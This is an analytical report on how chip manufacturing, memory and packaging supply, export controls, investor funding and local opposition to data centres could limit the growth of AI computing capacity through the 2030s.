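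AI companies can't keep outbidding phone makers indefinitely. TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, expects AI to use 36% of 3 nm capacity in 2026. If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year from 12% of output in 2025, while output grew by 30% a year, AI would need about two-thirds of output in 2029 and all of it in 2030 (own arithmetic). Processor factories could then become the tightest stage of supply, though they have had spare capacity so far.

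Manufacturers make HBM from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK Hynix has about 57% of the HBM market, and Samsung and Micron make nearly all the rest. The market was worth about $35 billion in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, but each chip also needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, while the H100 of 2022 has 80. New plants will add supply only gradually. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* lists an SK Hynix packaging and testing plant due at the end of 2027, and Samsung and Micron plants due in 2028. An SK Hynix plant in Indiana should become a major HBM site by 2030, according to 东方财富网's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

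Most high-end AI chips use CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), TSMC's version of advanced packaging. It connects the chips through a thin layer of silicon wiring, and the industry measures capacity in wafers of this material. AI chips took 98% of that capacity in late 2024, but TSMC has expanded faster than it planned. It originally aimed for 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and will pass 130,000, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

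Estimates for later years differ. Industry estimates give a 2027 target of 227,000 wafers a month, and some suppliers expect up to 260,000 by the end of that year. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* gives the 260,000 figure for a year later. Testing could also slow output, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and the next generation, Rubin, may take up to seven times as long.

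| Stage | Suppliers | Present output | Announced expansion | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | a few dozen machines a year (own estimate) | not estimated here | over a year (own estimate) |
| Advanced processors | TSMC, about 90% | 3.8 million wafers in 2025 | new plants in 2027 and 2028 | about two years for a plant |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $35 billion in 2025 | new plants from late 2027 to 2030 | four to five years for more wafers, according to SK Group |
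| Advanced packaging | mainly TSMC | about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 | 200,000–260,000 a month in 2027–2028 | seven to nine months for tools |

Other companies are taking on some of the packaging. Intel could package the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. ASE and Amkor, two packaging specialists, will mostly package server processors that would otherwise use TSMC capacity that could go to AI chips.

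### From wafers to gigawatts

Packaging is a convenient place to count AI chips because nearly all of them pass through it. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, that companies will ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million, and TSMC's customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers. Dividing chips by wafers gives 10.3 chips per wafer, but the true number is higher because some of the wafers go to server processors.

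A current AI chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The chips account for about 40% of a site's power, so each one needs about 2.5 kilowatts of site capacity:

26 million chips × 1 kW ÷ 0.4 = 65 GW

Past shipments give a lower figure. Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, when AI capacity was about 30 GW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 2027 chips would need 39 GW. They should need somewhat more, because many of the older chips were smaller and drew less than 1 kilowatt, and companies have retired some of them. A reasonable range for 2027 is 39–65 GW. This means 100,000 CoWoS wafers support roughly 1.5–2.6 GW of AI capacity (own arithmetic).

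The DIGITIMES forecast fits the recent trend. Industry estimates suggest that TSMC's capacity averaged 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, or about 1.27 million for the year. Demand for 2.165 million wafers would then mean growth of 1.7x. With chips that do 1.4 times as much work per watt, the computing added each year would grow about 2.4x, close to the growth of about 2.5x a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2024.

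Even the low estimate of 39 GW is well above the 24 GW a year that the IEA's server forecast implies for 2030. Some of the new chips will replace old ones and need no extra power. Others won't be in use until 2028, because a chip ships about eight weeks after packaging begins and then has to be installed. DIGITIMES also forecasts customer demand, and a packaging line can't finish a chip without its memory. If memory makers could supply enough for only two-thirds of the chips, the range would fall to 26–43 GW. The 2027 figure is therefore an upper limit on what chip supply allows.

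### How long the memory shortage could last

Memory makers expect a longer shortage than most outside analysts do. SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects it to last until 2030, according to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Samsung*, reports Samsung's forecast, and VGC's *Memory maker warns shortages will get worse in 2027* reports Micron's. TrendForce expects a shorter shortage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*, as does the Beijing consultancy Sigmaintell, according to Chiang (2026) in *Sigmaintell*.

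| Forecaster | Forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | shortage until the end of 2030 | strong orders from AI customers and the years needed to add wafers |
| Samsung | worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 | demand from large customers, who are signing multi-year contracts |
| Micron | tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | most of 2027's output already sold, new factories only in 2028 |
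| TrendForce | prices stable from mid-to-late 2027, falling in 2028 | weaker consumer and Chinese demand, then new factories |
| Sigmaintell | gap much narrower in 2027, possible pullback in 2029 | more DRAM capacity and changing demand from AI |

SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, explained the long forecast in March 2026 by saying that wafer supply was more than 20% short of demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, which suggests that customers also expect a long shortage. These contracts are better evidence than executives' statements because buyers are committing money. But they can also exaggerate demand, since a buyer who fears a shortage may reserve more than it needs, much as developers do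 in the grid queue.

TrendForce first notes that consumers are buying fewer phones and computers because memory has become so expensive. Chinese cloud companies have also begun to order less server memory. In a second, more pessimistic scenario, prices start falling as early as the last quarter of 2027. Investors have had similar doubts since the summer, when Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory shares had stalled. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were still down by about half from their peak, despite record profits.

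The two sides are partly forecasting different things. TrendForce's forecast covers memory prices in general, which could fall while HBM stays scarce. When phone sales fall, manufacturers can use the freed wafers for HBM, but they also need lines to stack and test it. Memory makers plan to start production at new plants in 2028, so SK Hynix's forecast holds only if AI demand outgrows those plants' output for about two more years. That is possible if packaging capacity keeps growing as TSMC plans. Ordinary memory will probably become easier to buy in 2028 and HBM between late 2028 and 2030, with the date depending more on AI spending than on factory schedules.

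### Why memory makers expand cautiously

A memory factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a company has to commit to one long before it knows what its chips will sell for. If several companies expand at once, their new factories open together and create a glut. Most of the cost of a finished factory is fixed, so its owner keeps producing as long as the price covers materials and power. Prices can then stay below the full cost of production for a year or more. All three large makers lost money on memory in the 2023 slump.

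The shortage, by contrast, has been extremely profitable. SK Hynix earned an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about 80% of its revenue. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in all of 2026, less than half of that quarter's profit (own arithmetic), and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, partly from one-off investment gains. Factories take time to build and equip, so SK Hynix couldn't spend all that money on them quickly, but it has also chosen to expand by less than its profits would allow.

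Plaintiffs in a class action instead accuse the three companies of coordinating to restrict supply. The claims are unproven, and fear of another glut would produce much the same behaviour. Multi-year contracts move some of the risk to customers, which could make the companies more willing to add capacity. Samsung is shifting 60% to 70% of its capacity to binding multi-year agreements. Kwak also expects the next downturn to be a slow decline, because he no longer considers AI memory a plain commodity. If he and his competitors act on that belief and are wrong, the next glut will be larger.

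### Dependence on Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Thirteen of its new plants will also be there. Its Arizona site can already make advanced processors, but TSMC flies the wafers to Taiwan because all of its advanced packaging is there. It plans to add packaging in Arizona, so dependence on Taiwan should start to weaken around 2028. Until then, an earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop most of the world's AI chip production, including chips that TSMC makes in the United States.

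Existing data centres would keep running but would get few new chips. If installed AI computing would otherwise grow 1.8x a year, a complete one-year stop would leave it about 44% below its expected level (own arithmetic). A longer stop would widen the gap, and rebuilding elsewhere would take several years because a new plant also needs EUV machines and experienced staff. Samsung and Intel could take some orders, though designers would first have to adapt their chips to a different process.

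This risk applies to every scenario up to 2036, whatever happens to electricity or investment. Its probability is very uncertain, but even an assumed 2% chance each year implies an 18% chance of at least one stoppage in ten years. China's export restrictions on rare earths, which some chipmaking equipment contains, pose a milder danger. Observer reports that TSMC has begun looking for equipment that needs less rare earth material.

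### Export rules

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, tightening and loosening the rules several times. It also restricts exports of the machines and memory needed to make such chips. These rules mostly change who gets the chips. For example, after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Chinese companies used much less of it and American chip designers took a larger share.

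Controls on equipment can also reduce total supply. In 2025 the US government announced it would end exemptions that let Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC send American tools freely to their Chinese plants. Liu (2025), in *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*, reports that Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China made about 10% of the world's DRAM. Officials intended to license tools to keep the plants running, but not to expand or modernise them.

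Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required chipmakers to presume that a processor made at 16/14 nm or below is a controlled AI chip if it meets certain transistor-count criteria, unless an approved designer attests otherwise. Most Chinese designers can no longer overcome that presumption (The Vanguard USA, *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule*, 2026). Previously, TSMC could check a design itself and conclude that it was below the limit.

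TSMC and Samsung reportedly responded by suspending some deliveries to Chinese customers while they apply for licences. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, citing the Financial Times, says the pause also affects smartphone chips, although regulators will probably approve those. Reuters' sources say TSMC will generally limit affected Chinese designers to the much older 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* in The Straits Times. TSMC has said publicly only that it will comply with the rules.

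The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Asian countries. If licences are slow, some of those servers will probably go to American sites, where new grid connections take years. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

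### How much China could make itself

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, accounted for roughly 6% of those shipped in 2025. It relies on a separate manufacturing chain that lacks EUV machines and has limited access to foreign HBM. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is already short of capacity, and the November rule will send it more customers. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

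Smuggling has made up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The total was therefore about 2 million H100-equivalents (own arithmetic). The chips Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone had that much computing power.

Huawei would have to increase its output about 16-fold to match the number of chips that all other designers shipped in 2025. That would take four years if its output doubled every year, and the rest of the world will have advanced by then. Chinese factories will probably supply a growing share of Chinese demand, but only 5% to 10% of the world's new AI computing in 2030. Their share of the world's new AI computing could reach 10% to 25% by 2036 if Chinese companies develop their own EUV machines and competitive HBM.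 Both ranges are this report's judgement. In either case, China could not replace Taiwan's output if a crisis halted production there before the mid-2030s.

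## Estimating how long investors will keep paying

Developers have to pay for chips, buildings and power equipment long before a site earns anything. Until 2025 the largest technology companies covered most of this with cash from their advertising, software and cloud businesses. In 2026 their capital spending caught up with that cash, so further growth in spending depends on AI revenue and on how much lenders and shareholders will add.

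### Capital spending and cash

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations produce minus its capital spending. A company whose free cash flow turns negative has to use savings, borrow or sell shares. In the first nine months of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined capital spending of $496.7 billion, and their operations produced $498 billion, according to figures in the Turkish newspaper Dünya (*Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, 2026). Capital spending had risen 93% from $257.4 billion a year earlier, while cash from operations had risen 24% from $401.7 billion.

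| Company | Capital spending, January–September 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | about $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $132 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $106 billion | about $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $496.7 billion | $720–740 billion | −$26 billion (own arithmetic) |

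The plans come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and the quarterly cash flows come from a Financial Times report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The companies themselves published all of these figures. Fitzgerald's nine-month total is higher, at over $515 billion, partly because he includes equipment that companies hold on finance leases.

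Microsoft recently cut $5 billion from its spending plan because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). The companies expect to spend more again in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion, which would leave free cash flow at about −$163 billion.

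We can estimate when such a gap would become hard to fund by assuming that spending rises from $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027 and keeps growing at that rate, 37% a year, while operating cash keeps growing by 24% a year (own arithmetic, in billions of dollars).

| Year | Capital spending | Operating cash | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 730 | 664 | 66 |
| 2027 | 1,000 | 823 | 177 |
| 2028 | 1,370 | 1,021 | 349 |
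| 2029 | 1,877 | 1,266 | 611 |

The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, or about $290 billion a year. At that pace they could cover the gap in 2027 and, with some share sales, in 2028. The 2029 gap is about twice their current annual bond issuance, so by then either AI revenue has to make cash grow faster or spending has to slow. If spending grew only as fast as cash after 2027, the 2029 gap would be about $270 billion, which today's bond market could absorb.

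The companies have already started to use outside money. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion to $125.1 billion in nine months. Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. Meta plans to sell up to $95 billion of new shares, and Alphabet has increased its own offerings to $84.75 billion, according to Business Standard's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI infrastructure push* (2026). SpaceX plans to triple its capital spending to $278 billion in 2027. An affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy chips and lease them to SpaceX in a deal worth about $40 billion.

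Shareholders have become less patient. The four companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their October results. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, partly because growth in its search business had slowed, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Negative free cash flow doesn't have to end in a retreat. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026) points out that Amazon also had an outflow of $23.5 billion in the year to June 2022. But this time the outflow is larger and Amazon's competitors have the same problem, so all of them will be looking for funds at once.

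Longer forecasts have quickly become outdated. Arshad reports a Citigroup projection that big technology companies will spend more than $2.8 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2029. If the count starts in 2025, the figures above put spending past $2.1 trillion by the end of 2027, leaving only $0.7 trillion for 2028 and 2029 combined (own arithmetic). Part of the difference arises because Citigroup counts only AI infrastructure, but the rest means that either its projection is too low or spending has to fall sharply after 2027.

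### Revenue from AI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the clearest view of what customers pay, because it filed its accounts in October before a planned share listing. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It spent $8.95 billion on computing, up from $2.33 billion. In the second quarter it made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion. The filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of this is an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's own value.

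Growth has since slowed. Revenue went from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the third-quarter figure from Bloomberg's reporting. Revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, and at that rate it would still more than quadruple in a year.

Anthropic needs growth on that scale to pay for the computing it has ordered. Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up named contracts worth about $637 billion. The two counts probably include different contracts. Spread evenly over seven years, the commitments would cost $91 billion to $114 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $67 billion (own arithmetic). The company also has $131 billion on hand. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1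 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, offers 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or $58 billion to $64 billion. Before that filing, some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

OpenAI has postponed its own listing to 2027 and has not published comparable accounts. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was spending $6 billion a year on computing in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Press reports in February 2026, based on unnamed sources, gave a lower target of roughly $600 billion of computing by 2030. Reports of its 2026 revenue also rest on unnamed sources, so OpenAI is a weak basis for judging whether the industry's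 spending pays off.

Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) reports that Amazon said in July its AI cloud and chip businesses each had revenue of more than $25 billion a year. The two figures may overlap. Some of this revenue comes from companies that the sellers finance. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and sell it computing. Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026) shows that its second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from its Anthropic stake. Such gains depend on Anthropic's valuation and bring in no cash until Amazon sells. If investors stopped funding AI developers, the cloud companies would lose customers and paper profits.

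### What a gigawatt has to earn

The break-even sum asks how much revenue a gigawatt of AI capacity must bring in each year to repay its cost with a return of 10%. A one-gigawatt site costs about $45 billion. Alphabet puts 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking, which it expects to last six years, and 35% into data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. Applying that split gives $29.25 billion for servers and $15.75 billion for the building and its power equipment, which the calculation assumes will last 20 years. The level yearly payment that repays a cost over n years at a return r is:

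yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The owner then needs $6.7 billion a year to cover the servers and about $1.9 billion to cover the building. If the site draws 80% of its maximum power on average, it uses about 7 million megawatt-hours a year, which cost $0.7 billion at $100 each. A similar amount for staff and repairs is a reasonable guess. The total is about $10 billion a year, or 22 cents for every dollar invested. With 400,000 chips at the site and customers using them 80% of the time, the owner has to charge about $3.60 per chip-hour.

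How long the chips last affects the result at least as much as their price. The table gives the revenue needed per gigawatt each year (own calculations).

| Life of the chips | Servers 30% cheaper | Base price | Servers 30% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $11.5 billion | $15.0 billion | $18.5 billion |
| 4 years | $9.7 billion | $12.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
| 6 years | $8.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
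| 8 years | $7.1 billion | $8.7 billion | $10.4 billion |

The six-year chip life is an accounting assumption. A chip can still work after six years but earn too little to be worth keeping. If performance per watt improves by 30% to 40% a year, new chips at that point do five to seven times as much work with the same electricity. An owner who can't get more power then has a strong reason to replace old chips early, while an owner with spare power can keep them. A long electricity shortage therefore raises the revenue each site needs.

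The price of computing may also fall as better chips arrive. If it falls 25% a year, a site with six-year chips has to earn about $17 billion in its first year to make up for earning only $4 billion in its sixth. Opening late is then especially costly because the owner loses the highest-earning year.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, passes this test so far. Fitzgerald puts its capital spending at $51.1 billion in the third quarter, or about $204 billion a year. At 22 cents per dollar, AWS needs about $45 billion more in yearly revenue, which is 25% growth on its current annual rate of $184 billion. Amazon (2026) reports growth of 39% and projects more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The real threshold is somewhat higher than 25%, because AWS also has to pay software staff and replace old servers.

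The required revenue is harder to reach for the industry as a whole. The 120 GW of AI capacity implied for 2030 would have to earn about $1.2 trillion a year from selling computing, more than six times what AWS earns today from all its services. AI developers would need to collect more than that from their customers, because they also have to pay staff and cover other costs. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of 2026, when it roughly broke even. At the same ratio, final customers would have to pay about $2.2 trillion a year. The figure could be lower, because companies such as Meta and Google use part of their capacity to improve services that already earn money from advertising.

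### Longer waits for larger projects

Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that uncertainty would slow the growth of computing even if AI remained profitable. Some economic models imply that investors should already be spending trillions of dollars (one, which Edelman and Ho call dubious, gives $25 trillion), but a thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if it failed. Investors will therefore probably expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and wait to see what each step earns before paying for the next.

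These waits get longer as projects grow. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, and buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. Edelman and Ho allow two to three years for very large data centres and power plants. At around $300 billion the chip industry needs new factories, which take four to five years. They summarise this as about one extra year for every tenfold increase in scale. The wait grows faster at the top of the range, by about 1.5 years per tenfold increase between a $3 billion data centre and a $300 billion expansion (own arithmetic).

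OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and Edelman and Ho estimate that this stock was growing 2.2x a year. A trillion dollars' worth is about 67 times as much, or 1.8 tenfold increases. At 2.2x a year, OpenAI would get there in 5.3 years, in late 2030. Adding a one-year delay for each tenfold increase moves the date only to 2032. Edelman and Ho's published result is later, about 2035, because they let the delays accumulate, with each round of investment waiting for the one before it and later rounds taking longer.

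The article gives no formula, but a simple reconstruction produces the same date. It divides the growth into rounds of 2.2x, each of which would take one year without delay. It then adds extra lead time to each round, at a rate of one year per tenfold increase in the stock between 2025 and the start of that round.

| Stock at start and end of the round | Extra lead time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
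| $15 billion to $33 billion | 0 | 1.0 years |
| $33 billion to $73 billion | 0.3 years | 1.3 years |
| $73 billion to $160 billion | 0.7 years | 1.7 years |
| $160 billion to $351 billion | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| $351 billion to $773 billion | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| $773 billion to $1 trillion, a third of a round | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| Total | | 9.3 years |

Counting from mid-2025, this gives late 2034. The rule is unclear, however, because the article adds a year of lead time per tenfold increase throughout, but its closing caveat says lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months". Using eight months gives mid-2033, and using four gives early 2032. Eight months would give about 2035 if each round waits for the lead time of the larger stock it is building, so the article may use the year and the eight months in slightly different senses. The date is therefore uncertain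 by about three years even if the reasoning is right.

Edelman and Ho name several other weaknesses in the estimate. Investors might learn to predict returns from test results instead of waiting for sales. Companies can also shorten lead times, as xAI did when it built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days, and they can apply for permits before they have the money. A government crash programme or automated construction could shorten lead times further. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to train enough workers, which could make the slowdown worse. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, but are less confident about its size.

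Spending has not slowed since they wrote. The four large companies nearly doubled theirs in 2026, and Anthropic's computing costs rose almost fourfold in a year. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because the reconstruction predicts only a small change so far. It predicts that growth will fall from 2.2x to 1.8x a year between mid-2026 and late 2027, and to about 1.5x from 2029. OpenAI's reported target of spending $600 billion from 2026 to 2030 would fit this, since it means growth of about 1.9x a year from $13 billion in 2025 (own arithmetic).

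But companies have not waited for returns, though the argument assumes they would. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments and Meta about $825 billion, so suppliers can start long projects before anyone knows what the current ones will earn. Sales of existing AI products have also given investors a quicker signal than the opening of each new site would. The evidence therefore supports the claim about lead times better than the claim about cautious investors.

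Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027 for a different reason. In his essays on AI and compute, he argues that recent gains relied on two kinds of spending that were cheap to increase at first. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. When reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a company can do ten times as much of it for 9% more money. Once it takes half, the same increase multiplies the whole budget by 5.5 (own arithmetic). The second is letting a model reason for longer, which raises the cost of every answer. If neither is still cheap to increase, further gains need larger total budgets, and investors would get less for each dollar.

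Forecasters who expect no such slowdown answer that new training methods may appear and that AI already speeds up AI research. Anthropic's revenue also grew 14-fold after reinforcement learning had become a large expense, so customers may pay much more for models that are only somewhat better. Revenue per dollar of computing matters more to investors than capability per dollar, and so far it shows no sign of the problem Ord describes.

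### How earlier booms ended

British railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Construction spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. Investors had paid a small deposit and owed the rest as work advanced, so companies could keep building until shareholders ran short of money. Companies abandoned about a third of the lines that Parliament had approved, but the network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850.

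The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s ended faster. Share prices peaked in early 2000, and within about three years American companies had cut their spending on networks roughly in half. Internet traffic kept growing, but the companies had borrowed in the expectation of much faster growth. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers the money to buy their products, and lost the sales and the loans when those customers failed. Much of the new fibre lay unused for years, and later internet companies got capacity cheaply.

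In both cases the money ran out while people were still using more of the service. Strong demand for AI computing therefore offers limited protection if borrowing costs rise or share prices fall. McKinsey's *Powering AI* says overbuilding of data centres is unlikely, because large companies with good credit do most of the construction and increasingly have contracts for the capacity. It also describes their cash flow as strong, but the third-quarter results no longer support that. McKinsey sees more risk among smaller AI companies and infrastructure firms that are borrowing heavily to grow, and a contraction would probably start with them. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have shown interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's new shares, which resembles the old equipment loans but is small compared with Meta's $95 billion plan.

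If funding tightened in 2027, companies would still take delivery of much of what they have already contracted to buy, so growth in installed AI computing might not slow visibly until 2028 or 2029. A one-gigawatt site that needs $10 billion a year to repay its cost needs only about $1.4 billion a year for electricity, staff and repairs, so its owner would keep it running even if computing prices fell by 80%. New construction would stop at those prices, but anyone who still had money could rent computing cheaply.

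Railways and fibre lasted for decades, but about two-thirds of the money spent on an AI data centre buys equipment that lasts about six years. After a contraction of that length, the chips would be nearly worthless. The buildings, grid connections and power plants would remain, and McKinsey notes that other customers could use the electricity. Companies that resumed building in the early 2030s could put new chips into sites that already had power, avoiding the longest waits of the first boom.

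## Estimating how far voters and governments will limit construction

A developer that has money, chips and a source of electricity still needs permission to build. In the United States, that permission comes mostly from local and state governments. On 3 November 2026, voters chose to limit data centres in nearly every place that held a vote on them. Published estimates of the capacity at risk range from about 2 GW to 159 GW. The low estimates include projects that a particular rule will delay, while the highest includes everything planned in states whose governors favour a pause.

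### The powers that can stop a data centre

Cities and counties use zoning to decide what owners may build on each piece of land. A council that wants time to write new rules can declare a moratorium, which usually means it stops accepting applications. The law firm Perkins Coie (2026) says moratoriums typically last 45 days to one year. Few places have proposed longer bans, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. In some places, residents can also collect signatures to put a limit on construction to a local vote.

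State agencies issue the air permits that on-site gas plants need, and many governors appoint the regulators who oversee electricity prices and grid connections. A state can therefore hold up a project that local zoning allows. Legislatures can also withdraw tax breaks.

Regulators can also change the price and contract terms in electricity tariffs. Most customers pay mainly for the electricity they use, but large users increasingly have to commit for many years. Nieboer (2026), in *Election Aftershocks*, reports that eight of ten large-user tariffs bill for 70% to 90% of the contracted demand over 10 to 20 years, whether or not the customer uses it. From January, Virginia will require 14-year commitments and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). A one-gigawatt site would need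 up to $1.5 billion in collateral, about 3% of what the site costs (own arithmetic). A large technology company can afford this, but a speculator probably can't. Rystad Energy expects such terms to have a more lasting effect than the pauses.

Some states go further and require developers to bring their own power. Delaware's governor signed such a law for new large electricity users on 26 August. A site that can't supply all its power immediately must present a ten-year plan for doing so, according to Delaware Public Media's *Slate of energy bills get Governor Meyer's signature* (2026). The power must also meet the state's renewable energy standards. Other measures in the package set a higher electricity rate for the largest users, make them cut demand at peak hours and deny them state tax incentives, WHYY's *Delaware governor signs legislation* (2026) reports.

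The law alone will stop little construction, because Delaware is a small market and ten years is longer than the wait for a gas turbine. But if the largest states copied it, developers would all need the same turbines and fuel cells and would wait longer for them.

### The votes of 3 November

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Some trackers count 45 or 46 measures, with similarly lopsided results.

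Many of the measures fell short of outright bans. Some last only 180 days, and the most common type capped electrical demand, typically at 25 MW, which still rules out any large AI site. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Piqua, Ohio, about 67% of voters backed an amendment aimed at a 1.4 GW Meta campus, and the city's voters also recalled the mayor.

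In votes on limiting construction, median support for limits was about 77%, both in counties Donald Trump had won and in counties Kamala Harris had won. Places that hold such votes are probably more hostile to construction than average, so polls are a better guide to national opinion, but they also show a majority against construction.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November | 76% oppose new data centres in their community |
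| ABC News, autumn | 72% oppose them in their community, 66% anywhere in the country |
| Annenberg Center, summer | 61% oppose them in their area |
| Heatmap and Embold | support for one nearby fell from 43% to 21% in a year |

The ABC figures come from American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), the Annenberg figure from Arshad, and the last row from Nieboer. MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* (2026) reports the exit poll, in which 56% also called data centres a crucial or major factor in choosing a congressional candidate. Even so, the cost of living and health care were among the biggest issues in the election, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026).

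### Texas and the states that may follow

Texas matters most because it has nearly 30% of the US data centre capacity due to open in 2028. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, called for an audit that led ERCOT to suspend its group study and stop letting new data centres of 75 MW or more draw power. On 21 September he told the state's environmental agency to halt data centre permits until ERCOT completed the audit, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

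The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. The grid pause had not visibly ended by 28 November, National Law Review reports. Its only clear exemption is for sites below 75 MW. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

A pause on drawing power costs developers much more than a pause on permits, because it can leave finished sites without electricity. Nieboer estimates that a year without electricity after chips are installed costs $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt, compared with under $1 million for a year's delay before construction starts.

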